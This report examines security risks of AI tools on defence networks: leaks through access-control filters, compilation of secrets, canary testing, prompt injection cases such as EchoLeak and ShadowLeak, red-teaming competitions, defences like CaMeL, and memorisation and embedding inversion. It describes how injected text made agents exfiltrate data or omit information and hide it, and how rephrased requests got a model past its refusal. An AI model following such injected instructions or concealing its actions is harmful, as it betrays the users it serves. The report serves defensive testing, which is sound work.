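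Late filtering also fails the non-interference test. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) studied widely used databases that may search all records before removing those a user can't see. The hidden records still affected response times or the scores of visible results, and an ordinary user could use these differences to reconstruct whole records or recover approximate text. The attacks need fairly flexible queries, so they would be harder through a chat window that restricts searches and hides scores, and might be easier through an agent that writes its own database queries.

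*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies, also concludes that early checks are much safer than late ones. It cites a test by Namboothiri in which searching first and filtering afterwards exposed forbidden material in 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing's late filter let nothing through, so Namboothiri was probably counting what the search fetched rather than what the user saw. An evaluation should report both what the search fetches and what the user sees.

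Filtering the finished answer is weaker still. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. It stopped all copying of longer passages, but an attacker who could adapt over three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a small model, because the model could reword them.

A filter that judges meaning could catch some paraphrases, but it also makes mistakes. In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) built such a filter from language models, and it was 85% accurate on 389 queries. According to the survey, a simple fixed filter did slightly better on a combined measure of precision and recall. Filters on answers are therefore more useful as a second check.

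Separate indexes remove other compartments' documents from the calculation, so they can't affect its results. However, *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) notes that a passage shared by several roles must then be stored once for each role. Ten compartments have 1,024 possible combinations, so an organisation can't easily build an index for each combination. A tool could instead search several indexes for someone with access to all of them, but it would have to give the merged answer their combined label.

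| Control | What it guarantees, if labels and identities are correct | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Filter before or during search | The model receives only permitted passages | Hidden documents may still affect ranking |
| Filter between search and model | The model receives only permitted passages | Timing and scores may give hidden data away; permitted passages may be lost |
| Filter on the answer | The answer contains nothing that the filter recognises as forbidden | Paraphrases; forbidden text in the model's input and logs |
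| Separate indexes | Search results don't depend on other compartments | Shared caches and models; duplicate storage |
| Separate models | The model has no fine-tuning from other compartments | High cost; users who need several compartments |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining a filter during the search, a second check on the results and separate storage for the most restricted material. This seems sensible for most defence tools. Developers need separate models only if they fine-tune on restricted documents, which they can usually avoid by leaving the documents in a searchable store.

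### When permitted documents add up to a secret

None of these controls deals properly with compilation. Suppose everyone at a naval base can read three notices. The canteen will serve 180 fewer breakfasts from Friday, the harbour office has booked two tugs for 5 a.m. that day, and the clinic has moved a ship's vaccinations forward to Wednesday. Someone asks the tool what is changing this week, and it replies that a ship with a crew of about 180 will probably sail at dawn on Friday.

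A document-by-document check approves all three notices. Under Bell-LaPadula, the answer takes the highest label among its sources, which is unclassified. The answer also satisfies non-interference, because it depends only on documents the user may read. The secret comes from combining the notices, and the combination has no label of its own. Officials could label combinations they already know to be sensitive, but a store of 50,000 documents contains about 1.25 billion pairs and far more groups of three.

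A patient clerk could work out restricted information by combining permitted pieces, even without AI. The tool makes this quicker, and may do it for someone who wasn't looking for the restricted information. A report on generative AI from the Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton business school, gives a military example. A satellite image of a field may be unclassified, but adding its date, time and location and details of the satellite's orbit can make the result highly classified. The report argues that a person will always need to review such judgements about classification, and that splitting documents into passages can make them harder.

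The DoD guide says that plans for protecting data should consider the risks of aggregation, also called compilation. It calls for discussions between cybersecurity staff, data scientists, data owners and the officials responsible for classification. The last two groups are particularly important because an engineer may not know that a breakfast order is sensitive. The guide also recommends output reviews, after which the authorising official decides whether to move a tool to a higher category. These reviews come too late to stop the first few sensitive summaries, so the tool also needs a check on each answer or a person who reviews answers before they go to a wider audience.

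### Can AI fix the labels?

Every permission filter depends on correct labels, so the Pentagon's trial of AI-aided classification could affect many other tools. The trial uses the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). DefenseScoop reports that deployment is due to start within six months of the October memo. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have traditionally made.

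The department has published no error rate for ACME. The "high error rates" in the Air Force's August notice are those of the existing manual process, and the notice gives no figure for them. There is therefore no public evidence that ACME labels documents more accurately than people do. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models the trial would use.

Testers should report under-classification and over-classification separately for each level and compartment, because the two errors do different kinds of harm and a single accuracy figure would not be enough to judge ACME's labelling. If ACME labelled the 140-million-page paper backlog and put 0.1% of the pages too low, 140,000 pages would be under-classified.

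The pattern of mistakes also matters, because one system may mislabel every document of a certain kind, whereas two officials may make different errors. Every tool that relies on the system's labels will repeat its mistake. In a fair trial, ACME and trained officials would label the same documents independently, and a panel would settle the disagreements. The panel should also check a sample of the documents on which ACME and the officials agreed, because both could be wrong.

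### Testing who can see what

A *canary* is a harmless, unique item that testers plant so that they can identify a leak if it appears in output to someone without access. For example, they might write a restricted report stating that the harbour master at an invented port keeps a parrot called Quillon. They should add the report through the normal process, so that the test covers how documents are split and labelled. They first ask about the parrot as a user who may read the report. If the tool can't find it for that user, its absence from later answers doesn't show that the access controls work. They then ask as a user without access and check the answer, the model's input, the cache and the assistant's memory. The canary should include a fact as well as an unusual phrase, because a model may reword the phrase but still reveal the fact. Testers can also withdraw a user's access and measure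 how long the canary remains available to that user.

In a paired-user test, evaluators ask the tool the same question from two test accounts that are identical except for one permission. The tool passes only if it gives the information to the account with the permission and withholds it from the other. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) explains that a test with only forbidden requests can't distinguish a tool that refuses only those requests from one that always refuses.

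To check non-interference, testers can ask a question 50 times with the restricted canary in the store and 50 times without it, always as the same user, who is not allowed to read the canary. If the tool refuses 20 times with the canary and 3 times without it, the refusals reveal that the document exists.

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) measures leaks in search results in two ways: the share of queries that return any forbidden passage, and the share of returned passages that are forbidden. If 100 queries return five passages each, and 40 of those queries return one forbidden passage, the first measure is 40% and the second is 8%. Reporting only the second would make the problem look small. The researchers also found that some methods of separating groups' embeddings kept search results apart but still revealed which access group a document belonged to.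 In a defence system, that alone might disclose a secret programme's interest in a subject.

These tests should include users who have an account and some legitimate access, since need-to-know rules are meant to restrict them. Liu and colleagues found that only 16 of the 118 studies in their survey considered an authorised user, and only 11 let an attacker adapt over several questions. Published attack success rates are therefore weak evidence of what a curious employee with a clearance and plenty of time could obtain.

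To test for compilation, classification officials can write sets of harmless documents that together support a sensitive but invented conclusion, along with similar sets that don't. Testers then ask for the conclusion directly, ask for a general summary and spread the questions over several conversations. The tool should withhold or flag the sensitive conclusions while still summarising the ordinary sets. Because officials have to choose the combinations in advance, a good result is only weak evidence of how the tool handles combinations that nobody thought of.

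Finally, testers need to check whether investigators could reconstruct a leak from the *audit records*, the logs of who did what. If the tool searches through a shared account, the database log may show only that the account opened a file. The tool's own log therefore has to name the person behind each request. It should also record the permissions in force at the time and which retrieved passages reached the model. A tester can ask a scripted series of questions from several accounts, then give the logs to an investigator who hasn't seen the script and ask who saw each canary. The DoD guide lets authorising officials accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system if they document their reasons. Going without monitoring is hard to justify for a tool with restricted documents, and the Army's 2025 assessment of its NGC2 command prototype treated poor visibility of users' activity as a serious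 weakness.

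## Can hostile text in a document turn the tool against its user?

An analyst may be authorised to read a document that an enemy wrote. If an AI tool reads it for the analyst, the enemy's text enters the model's input, and a permission filter would not normally remove it because the analyst is allowed to see it. The text may contain instructions, and the model may follow them. Prompt injection of this kind lets someone with no account, clearance or network connection influence what the tool does for an authorised user.

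### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Well-written ordinary software keeps commands and data apart. If someone registers a ship under the name "Delete all records", a database stores the name as text and deletes nothing. Language models lack this separation. According to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attackers exploit the fact that agents usually receive trusted instructions and outside data in a single input. Developers can mark where a document begins and ends and train the model to give the user's request more weight than the document's contents. But this training only makes the model more likely to follow the user's request, and the right wording in a document may overcome that tendency.

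Developers can't solve the problem by telling the model to ignore every instruction in a document, because analysts need many of them. A harbour survey may include an instruction for pilots to keep north of a wreck, and a useful answer would repeat it. Whether the tool should act on an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, which may not be clear from the text alone.

Unlike most office workers, intelligence analysts handle hostile documents every day, in captured laptops, intercepted messages and foreign websites. The people who wrote this material may expect an enemy to read it. In 1943 British officers left a corpse with false papers about invasion plans off the coast of Spain for German intelligence to find. Those papers had to convince human readers, but an adversary today could also target software. For example, a line on page 212 of a 400-page logistics file could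 instruct any software that summarises the file to leave out one fuel depot. An analyst who captures the file and asks the tool for a list of depots may never open page 212 and see the instruction.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot pass an organisation's private information to an outsider. Copilot answers questions using the emails, files and messages that its user can open. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from public accounts, without reproducing the attack.

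The attacker's email looked like ordinary business correspondence, and the recipient didn't have to click on anything. When the recipient later asked Copilot about a project, Copilot's search retrieved the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email led the model to put the most sensitive details from its input into the web address of an image in its answer. The recipient's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker's server. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so the recipient would have noticed at most a broken image.

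Anything Copilot had retrieved for the recipient could have leaked this way. The leak could happen without Copilot exceeding the recipient's access rights, so a permission filter would not have detected it.

Microsoft had three safeguards that should have helped. A detector looked for injected instructions but let the email through because the attacker had written it as if to a human colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed a less common way of writing them. A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites, but one of the approved Microsoft services would fetch pages from anywhere on request. Each safeguard might well have passed tests against the attacks its designers had in mind.

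Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them. A copy of the software on an isolated military network would have stayed vulnerable until someone transferred the update to that network. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

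The same paper describes a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a user's Gmail account. Hidden text in an email led the research agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained them. The attack worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests. The request came from the service's servers, so monitoring software on the user's computer and network might have recorded nothing. Defenders of a military tool in a commercial cloud would therefore need the provider's logs as well as their own.

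Reddy and Gujral recommend that a tool use emails from outside the organisation only when the user asks for them. This rule would probably have stopped EchoLeak however the attacker worded the email, but they didn't test it or any of their other proposals. It would also hamper an intelligence tool, whose purpose is often to combine outside material with internal reports.

### How testers measure resistance

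ETH Zurich researchers released an early and influential test, AgentDojo, in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario the agent has a legitimate task, such as summarising messages, but one of the items it reads contains instructions for a harmful second task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the second task. The test measures both how well agents do the legitimate tasks and how well they resist attack, according to the *AgentDojo* guide in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests.

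CAISI used the AgentDojo framework to test an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The best of the framework's standard attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's workspace environment, and tried them on workspace tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the setting where a tool runs.

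CAISI also looked at five attack tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting a user's largest files. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. The average must combine tasks that usually worked with at least one that rarely did, because 25 attempts with a 57% chance each would almost always succeed. An authorising official needs the figures for each task, because stealing files is much worse than sending a harmless email.

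Public competitions let more people look for weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran with support from the UK institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply. Software checked the action, and a language model checked the reply.

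Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants attacked Opus 4.5 successfully at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, so it looks less secure by that measure. Successes continued at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

The participants had some advantages over a real attacker. They could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn to cause it, whereas a real attacker might build up to it over several.

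Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks, those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other competition models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never succeeded on Opus 4.5. One template, with only small wording changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An adversary could therefore develop attacks on a strong public model and have a good chance of success against a military tool it has never seen.

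More capable models weren't reliably more resistant to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a model's score on hard science questions and how often attacks on it succeeded, and with 13 models it could easily have arisen by chance. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such comparisons can help users choose between models. The field changes quickly, and according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, including in August 2026.

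### Good scores and determined attackers

Models released in September 2026 resist attacks from these competitions much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario has an 8.5% chance of success against Astra, down from 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 on a nearly identical set of about 1,800 attacks. For most models from other developers, the figure was between 24% and 53%.

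These low scores come from fixed sets of attacks developed against other models. Anthropic notes that models targeted in a competition usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, because the attacks suit their weaknesses. A newer model benefits from never having been a target, and its developers may also have trained it on similar attacks. Real attackers, however, choose their wording after the defences are in place.

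Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how much difference this makes in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to get forbidden answers. Most of the defences' creators had reported attack success rates close to zero. Nasr and colleagues used programs that repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and improved the wording. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. On a selection of scenarios, the programs succeeded in 69% of cases, and the contest participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

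Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 show a similar gap. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then made 200 attempts at each scenario against Fable 5.1. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts. A version with longer and more varied training succeeded in 56.87%, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios.

| Model or defence | Success of existing attacks | Success of attacks developed for the test |
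|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 11% | 81% |
| Repeating the user's request after the document (Nasr and colleagues) | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection (Nasr and colleagues) | 2% | 96% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in coding (Anthropic) | 0.3% within 15 attempts | 57% per attempt |

The two figures for Fable 5.1 come from different scenarios, so only part of the gap is due to the attacker. Shade also had unusual advantages, because it had practised on the same scenarios used in the test and could keep trying after a hundred failures. Anthropic treats the result as a stress test, not a forecast. However, a foreign intelligence service could also practise on a similar model first.

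The tests also showed a problem with how Fable 5.1's safeguards interact. A separate safeguard, meant to stop people from using the model for hacking, passes some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the stronger Shade test, it passed on about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, although those attacks may have been easier to resist, since the safeguard hadn't flagged them. An assessor who tested only Fable 5.1 would have missed the weakness. Defence assessors therefore need to know every model that a tool might use, including any that take over when the main one is busy or blocked.

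Results can also vary greatly by type of work. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In the coding test, the stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model. Neither test involved working with a store of captured documents, so the browser result would be a poor reason to trust Opus 5 with one.

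### Training the model to resist

Developers can train a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to carry on with the user's task. This works badly when the set of examples is fixed. Meta SecAlign was trained in roughly this way, and Nasr and colleagues still beat it 96% of the time. In earlier research on image recognition, training on attacks gave real protection only when an attacker kept finding new weaknesses during training.

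OpenAI now does something similar with an automated attacker, GPT-Red. In OpenAI's own tests of hostile text from third parties, 96.23% of attacks failed against GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.79% failed against Astra, so training may still work despite the failures of 2025. But GPT-Red both helped to train Astra and supplied the test, so the 8.5% from Gray Swan's attacks is better evidence of how Astra would do against unfamiliar attackers.

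OpenAI intends the training to preserve Astra's ability to do legitimate tasks, but doesn't give a task-completion score with its injection results. A buyer would need to measure task completion separately. Training doesn't restrict what users may ask the tool to do, which is an advantage for intelligence work.

### Detecting hostile text

A detector is usually a smaller model that reads documents before the main model does and blocks any that seem to contain an attack. Nasr and colleagues beat three commonly used detectors more than 90% of the time and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of their attacks resembled ordinary office procedures, so a detector that blocked everything similar would also block a lot of real work. The detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

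Detection can still prevent many attacks from succeeding. Anthropic's detectors inspect the results of each search or command before the model uses them. They cut the stronger Shade attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. However, Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the detectors. The detectors would therefore help a lot against an attacker who could plant only one document, but not against one who could plant hundreds. In a browser test that combined the detectors with a check on the agent's actions, no attack succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios, but the test used a fixed set of attacks.

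Anthropic's results don't include the share of legitimate tasks that the detectors interrupted. For an intelligence agency, that share would matter for security too, because if a tool discards any document that looks like an attack, an adversary can hide a genuine document by adding a crude injection to it. A safer design would set the document aside for a person to read, and would tell the analyst that the answer left it out.

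### Limiting what the text can influence

A third approach assumes that some attacks will deceive the model and limits the damage they can do. The best-known example is CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers from Google and ETH Zurich. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which cannot take actions, reads the untrusted documents and extracts particular values from them. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks each action against a policy.

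Suppose the logistics analyst asks an agent to find a port that can repair the frigate and to email the port's harbour master. The plan might be to search the surveys, extract the depth of each dry dock, choose a port, look up the harbour master in an approved directory and send a message. A hostile survey can't add a step that sends the frigate's damage report to someone else, because the model that wrote the plan never read the survey. If an address from the survey replaced the one from the directory, the policy could block the email.

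*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the method doesn't need access to a model's inner workings, so an organisation can use it with a commercial model it can't inspect. Unlike CaMeL, a simple rule that permits email would let an injected instruction send sensitive data in a plausible message. But CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of the programming language Python, and some of the language's features make it hard to prove how information will flow. The paper therefore favours a stricter language.

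*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. That drop may be acceptable for an agent that can send messages from a classified network. However, the guarantees cover only actions that the security policies restrict, so a careless policy can still permit a leak.

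CaMeL is a form of *information-flow control*, in which software tracks data as it moves through a system and restricts where it can go. A defence tool would need to track both how secret each item is, as in the Bell-LaPadula rules, and how far the tool can trust it, as in the Biba model. An agent that had read both a captured file and a secret report might then be allowed to draft a summary but need a person's approval to send it anywhere.

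*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes several types of defence. Some let agents use untrusted data freely but block particular dangerous actions, while others keep such data away from the part of the agent that makes the plan. Others use a second language model to write restrictions that suit the user's request, so people don't have to write a policy for every task. The quality of those restrictions depends on how well the second model interprets the request.

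All these designs work best when the plan doesn't depend on what the documents say. An analyst might ask an agent to read a seized phone and follow up on anything suspicious. The agent can't plan its next search until it has read the messages, so the phone's owner can influence what it does. A strict design would refuse the task or ask for approval at every step, and analysts who see fifty requests an hour will soon approve them without reading them. A better compromise for such work is probably to let the agent search freely but give it no way to send, delete or change anything.

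### Does an isolated network solve the problem?

EchoLeak ended with a request to an internet server, and a tool on SIPRNet can't make such a request. SIPRNet's isolation also prevents attackers from seeing how the tool responds, so they can't easily improve a failed attack. These are major advantages, but GenAI.mil's unclassified service doesn't fully share them because NIPRNet isn't isolated.

An attack can do harm even if no information leaves the network. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A successful attack made the assistant mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which otherwise looked normal. The captured logistics file could have the same effect on a secret network. The analyst's list of fuel depots would be missing one depot, and a commander might then leave it out of a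 plan. If the tool saved the list as a new document, other analysts might later retrieve it with no reason to suspect that an enemy had influenced it. The list therefore needs to carry the same warning as the captured file.

Isolation also does little to stop people already on the network. An employee who can add a document to a shared store could include instructions to copy related reports into an open folder. The tool might ignore the instructions when that employee asks a question, since the employee's access doesn't let it open the reports, but follow them when a colleague with more access asks one. Neither person would have directly opened a file they weren't allowed to read. An attacker may not need to plant a document at all. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier Gray Swan competition, gives an example in which a user persuaded an assistant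 to reveal another patient's medical records.

Hostile text can reach an isolated network fairly easily because staff import material for analysis. The equipment at the boundary can check files for malicious software and forbidden formats, but an injection may be an ordinary sentence in a genuine document. Information also leaves the network when officials release a report to allies or transfer it to a less secret network. If an injection caused the tool to put a restricted detail into a draft for release, the detail could leave by a permitted route, as data could through an approved Microsoft service in EchoLeak. Only the boundary checks and the person reviewing the draft could stop it.

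Testers can look for these failures without an outside connection. They could prepare two copies of a captured file that lists an invented fuel depot, and add an instruction to one copy telling the tool to omit the depot. If the tool lists the depot in 49 of 50 answers from the clean copy and in 12 of 50 from the other, the instruction is working. The testers should then rewrite the instruction to get past any defences the tool has, and repeat the test. They can also add hostile documents from a junior account, ask questions from a senior one, and check whether any canaries appear in shared folders or in drafts for release.

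## Can information be recovered from the model, its index or its logs?

After the logistics analyst signs out, the question about the damaged frigate stays in the tool's log, perhaps with the harbour survey and the answer. There may also be copies in places the analyst doesn't know about. Someone who obtains any of these records can read it without bypassing the permission filter or manipulating the model.

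The table lists the main places where sensitive text can remain. A model's *weights* are the numerical values that training adjusts, and *telemetry* is the usage and fault data that software sends back to its supplier.

| Place | What may remain | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Facts and phrases from any documents that developers used for training | Return to an earlier version, or retrain |
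| Index | Passages and their embeddings | Delete every passage that came from the document |
| Caches | Recent answers and partly processed text | Clear the cache |
| Conversation histories and logs | Questions, retrieved passages and answers | Delete them, which also destroys evidence |
| Supplier telemetry | Fault reports, which may include users' text | Get the supplier to delete it |
| Backups | Copies of any of these | Destroy the backups or their encryption keys |

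### Reading a document or learning from it

A model's weights don't change when it processes a document to answer a question. Once the software has cleared the model's input and the caches, the model can't reveal the document to the next user. But if developers train the model on the document, they adjust the weights to make the document's text more probable, and some of that text may then appear in answers to people who aren't allowed to read it.

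Until 2026, language models on US classified networks processed classified data but weren't trained on it. In March, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing letting companies such as OpenAI and xAI train models on classified data. These would be separate versions for military use, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* adds that the training would take place in accredited data centres and the department would still own the data. Company staff with clearances would see the data only in rare cases. The department planned to test the idea first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

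### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model has *memorised* a passage if its weights encode it so well that the model gives it a very high probability. *Extraction* means getting the model to reproduce the passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test. Testers take 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from the training data, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with the other 50.

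In *membership inference*, the attacker already has a text and wants to know whether developers trained the model on it. One method is to compare the probability the model gives the text with the probability it gives similar texts from elsewhere. Whether a text was in the training data can itself be sensitive. For example, a foreign ministry that obtained a US intelligence model might test it with one of its own secret telegrams. Evidence that the telegram was in the training data would show that the Americans had intercepted it. The DoD guide lists membership inference among the threats to the systems on which developers build models.

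### Measuring how much a model has memorised

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced a more sensitive measure, *exposure*, in *The Secret Sharer* (2018), and used it on Google's Smart Compose, which suggests text to people writing emails. Testers put a made-up secret into the training data, train the model, and rank every possible value of the secret by the probability the model gives it. This uses the same idea as the canary documents in access tests, but here the canary has to go in before training. With *N* possible values and the true one at rank *r*,

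exposure = log₂ *N* − log₂ *r*.

A six-digit code has a million possible values, and log₂ 1,000,000 is about 19.9. If the model ranks the true code first, the exposure is 19.9 bits. If it ranks the code 1,000th, the exposure is 19.9 − 10.0, or about 10 bits. A model that had learnt nothing would rank the code at random, so the exposure would reach 10 bits only one time in 1,000.

A leak of ten bits is already serious if an attacker can see the rankings and test guesses, for instance on a door lock. The attacker would need at most 1,000 guesses, compared with about 500,000 on average without the rankings. An ordinary extraction test would probably miss this leak, because the model may never write the code in an answer.

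The result depends heavily on how testers present the canary. For *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned models to give answers that included a four-digit code. They left the code visible in the model's input in some training runs and blacked it out in others. They then hid the code and measured exposure, which for a four-digit code can reach about 13.3 bits. With a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model, median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 repetitions if the code had been visible during training, but reached the maximum by 16 repetitions if it had been blacked out. When the code was visible, the model could copy it instead of memorising it.

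This suggests that the training task strongly affects how much a model memorises. A team might fine-tune a model to summarise submarine patrol reports, with each report in the input, or to answer questions about the patrols without the reports. The second model is much more likely to memorise where the submarines went. However, Schwarzschild and colleagues studied only fine-tuning in which the model learns to predict the answer and not the input. Their result for summarisation therefore does not show that a model would memorise little if developers trained it to predict every word of the reports.

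Timing also affected the results. When each training step had the same strength, codes that appeared eight times in the last fifth of training had a median exposure of 13.3 bits, compared with 3.7 for codes in the first fifth. When the steps became weaker over time, as they do in many real training runs, late codes had a median of 1.3 bits and early ones 8.8. Codes that appeared four times rose from 3.4 bits to the maximum when the researchers added other canaries that appeared more often. Defence testers should therefore place canaries at several points in training, with different numbers of repetitions, and measure exposure with the secret both visible and hidden. This requires the developers' cooperation, so a buyer can't run the test on a model that someone has already fine-tuned.

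### Extraction from commercial models

Commercial models can reproduce far more than a short code. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four models the opening of a book, asked them to continue it word for word, and kept asking for more (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost exactly, and Grok 3 produced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but produced 95.8% after 258 randomly altered versions of the request. GPT-4.1 needed 5,179 versions and stopped at the end of the first chapter, having produced 4% of the book.

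These were the best results. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. Harry Potter is an unusually easy target because so many copies and quotations are online. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that memorisation increases with model size and with the number of times a text is repeated in the training data. A secret report that appears there once should be much harder to extract than a famous novel. But military writing is repetitive, and the same paragraph may appear in an order, its annexes and a month of daily reports. An insider who knows the standard opening of those reports can also give the model the first line.

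Tests can overstate memorisation as well as miss it. If testers include a passage in the request and ask for it back, a capable model will copy it whether or not it was in the training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the results with those for similar texts the model has never seen. For a defence model, testers could invent patrol reports in the usual format and train the model on only half of them. If the model completes 30 of 100 reports it was trained on and 28 of 100 it was not, it is mostly predicting standard phrases. If it completes only 2 of the 100 unseen reports, it has memorised some of the training reports.

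### Turning embeddings back into text

An attacker who steals an index of embeddings can use *embedding inversion* to turn some of these lists of numbers back into text. The best-known method, vec2text, starts with a model that guesses the text from its embedding. Software computes the embedding of the guess, and a second model compares it with the stolen one and revises the guess. The software repeats these steps until the two embeddings stop getting closer.

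*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tests vec2text on two commercial embedding models and an older open one, with up to five revisions. It assumes an attacker who has stolen some embeddings, knows which model produced them and can run other texts through that model. The table gives the share of texts the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

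| Embedding model | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| GTR-base | 11.1% | 14.8% |

Each text had only 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a short sentence. Many passages in a document store are several times longer and probably harder to recover exactly. The health questions may have done worst because they often use the same phrases, such as "What are the symptoms of". Many inexact reconstructions were close in meaning to the originals, but Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often the attack got names and numbers right. A reconstruction from the logistics tool with the wrong ship or date would be much less useful to an enemy.

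Still, an attacker could probably go beyond five revisions. In its original tests, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly at its strongest settings, though on different data. The attack doesn't require a large laboratory. Elaasar and Lopes trained both parts of it on OpenAI's embeddings in about 62 hours, using five graphics processors and public web pages.

Newer methods need even less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which needs no special training and no stolen pairs of texts and embeddings, as long as the attacker can query the embedding model. All the methods the paper compares need either access to the model or such pairs. Keeping the embedding model private therefore helps, but an insider could add documents to the store, copy their embeddings and use the pairs to build an attack.

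An index therefore needs the same classification, access limits and backup rules as its source documents. Engineers shouldn't copy it to a less secure computer to fix a fault, even if it contains only numbers. Many indexes also store each passage as plain text beside its embedding, so a thief can read the passages without inversion. Adding random noise to the embeddings can make inversion harder, but enough noise will also make searches less accurate.

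### Training on less, and learning less from it

The most reliable way to keep a document out of the weights is to leave it in a searchable store, where staff can also delete it later. This doesn't protect the index or the logs, and a model without special training may be worse at unusual military tasks.

If a team needs to train on restricted documents, it can start by removing duplicates. Earlier research cited by Schwarzschild and colleagues found that this reduces memorisation. Software easily finds identical copies, but it may miss the same fact stated in different words. Removing duplicates doesn't make rare secrets safe either. In one of the OpenAI experiments, a small model showed signs of memorising codes that appeared only twice, and many codes that appeared four times were extractable.

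*Differential privacy* gives a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of training. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. Take two sets of training data, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one record, and a training method *M* that involves some randomness. The method is ε-differentially private if

P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*)

for all such pairs and every set *S* of possible trained models. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value is stronger. Most practical versions add a small number, δ, to the right-hand side, which slightly weakens the guarantee. Developers usually cap the influence of each record on each training step and then add random noise.

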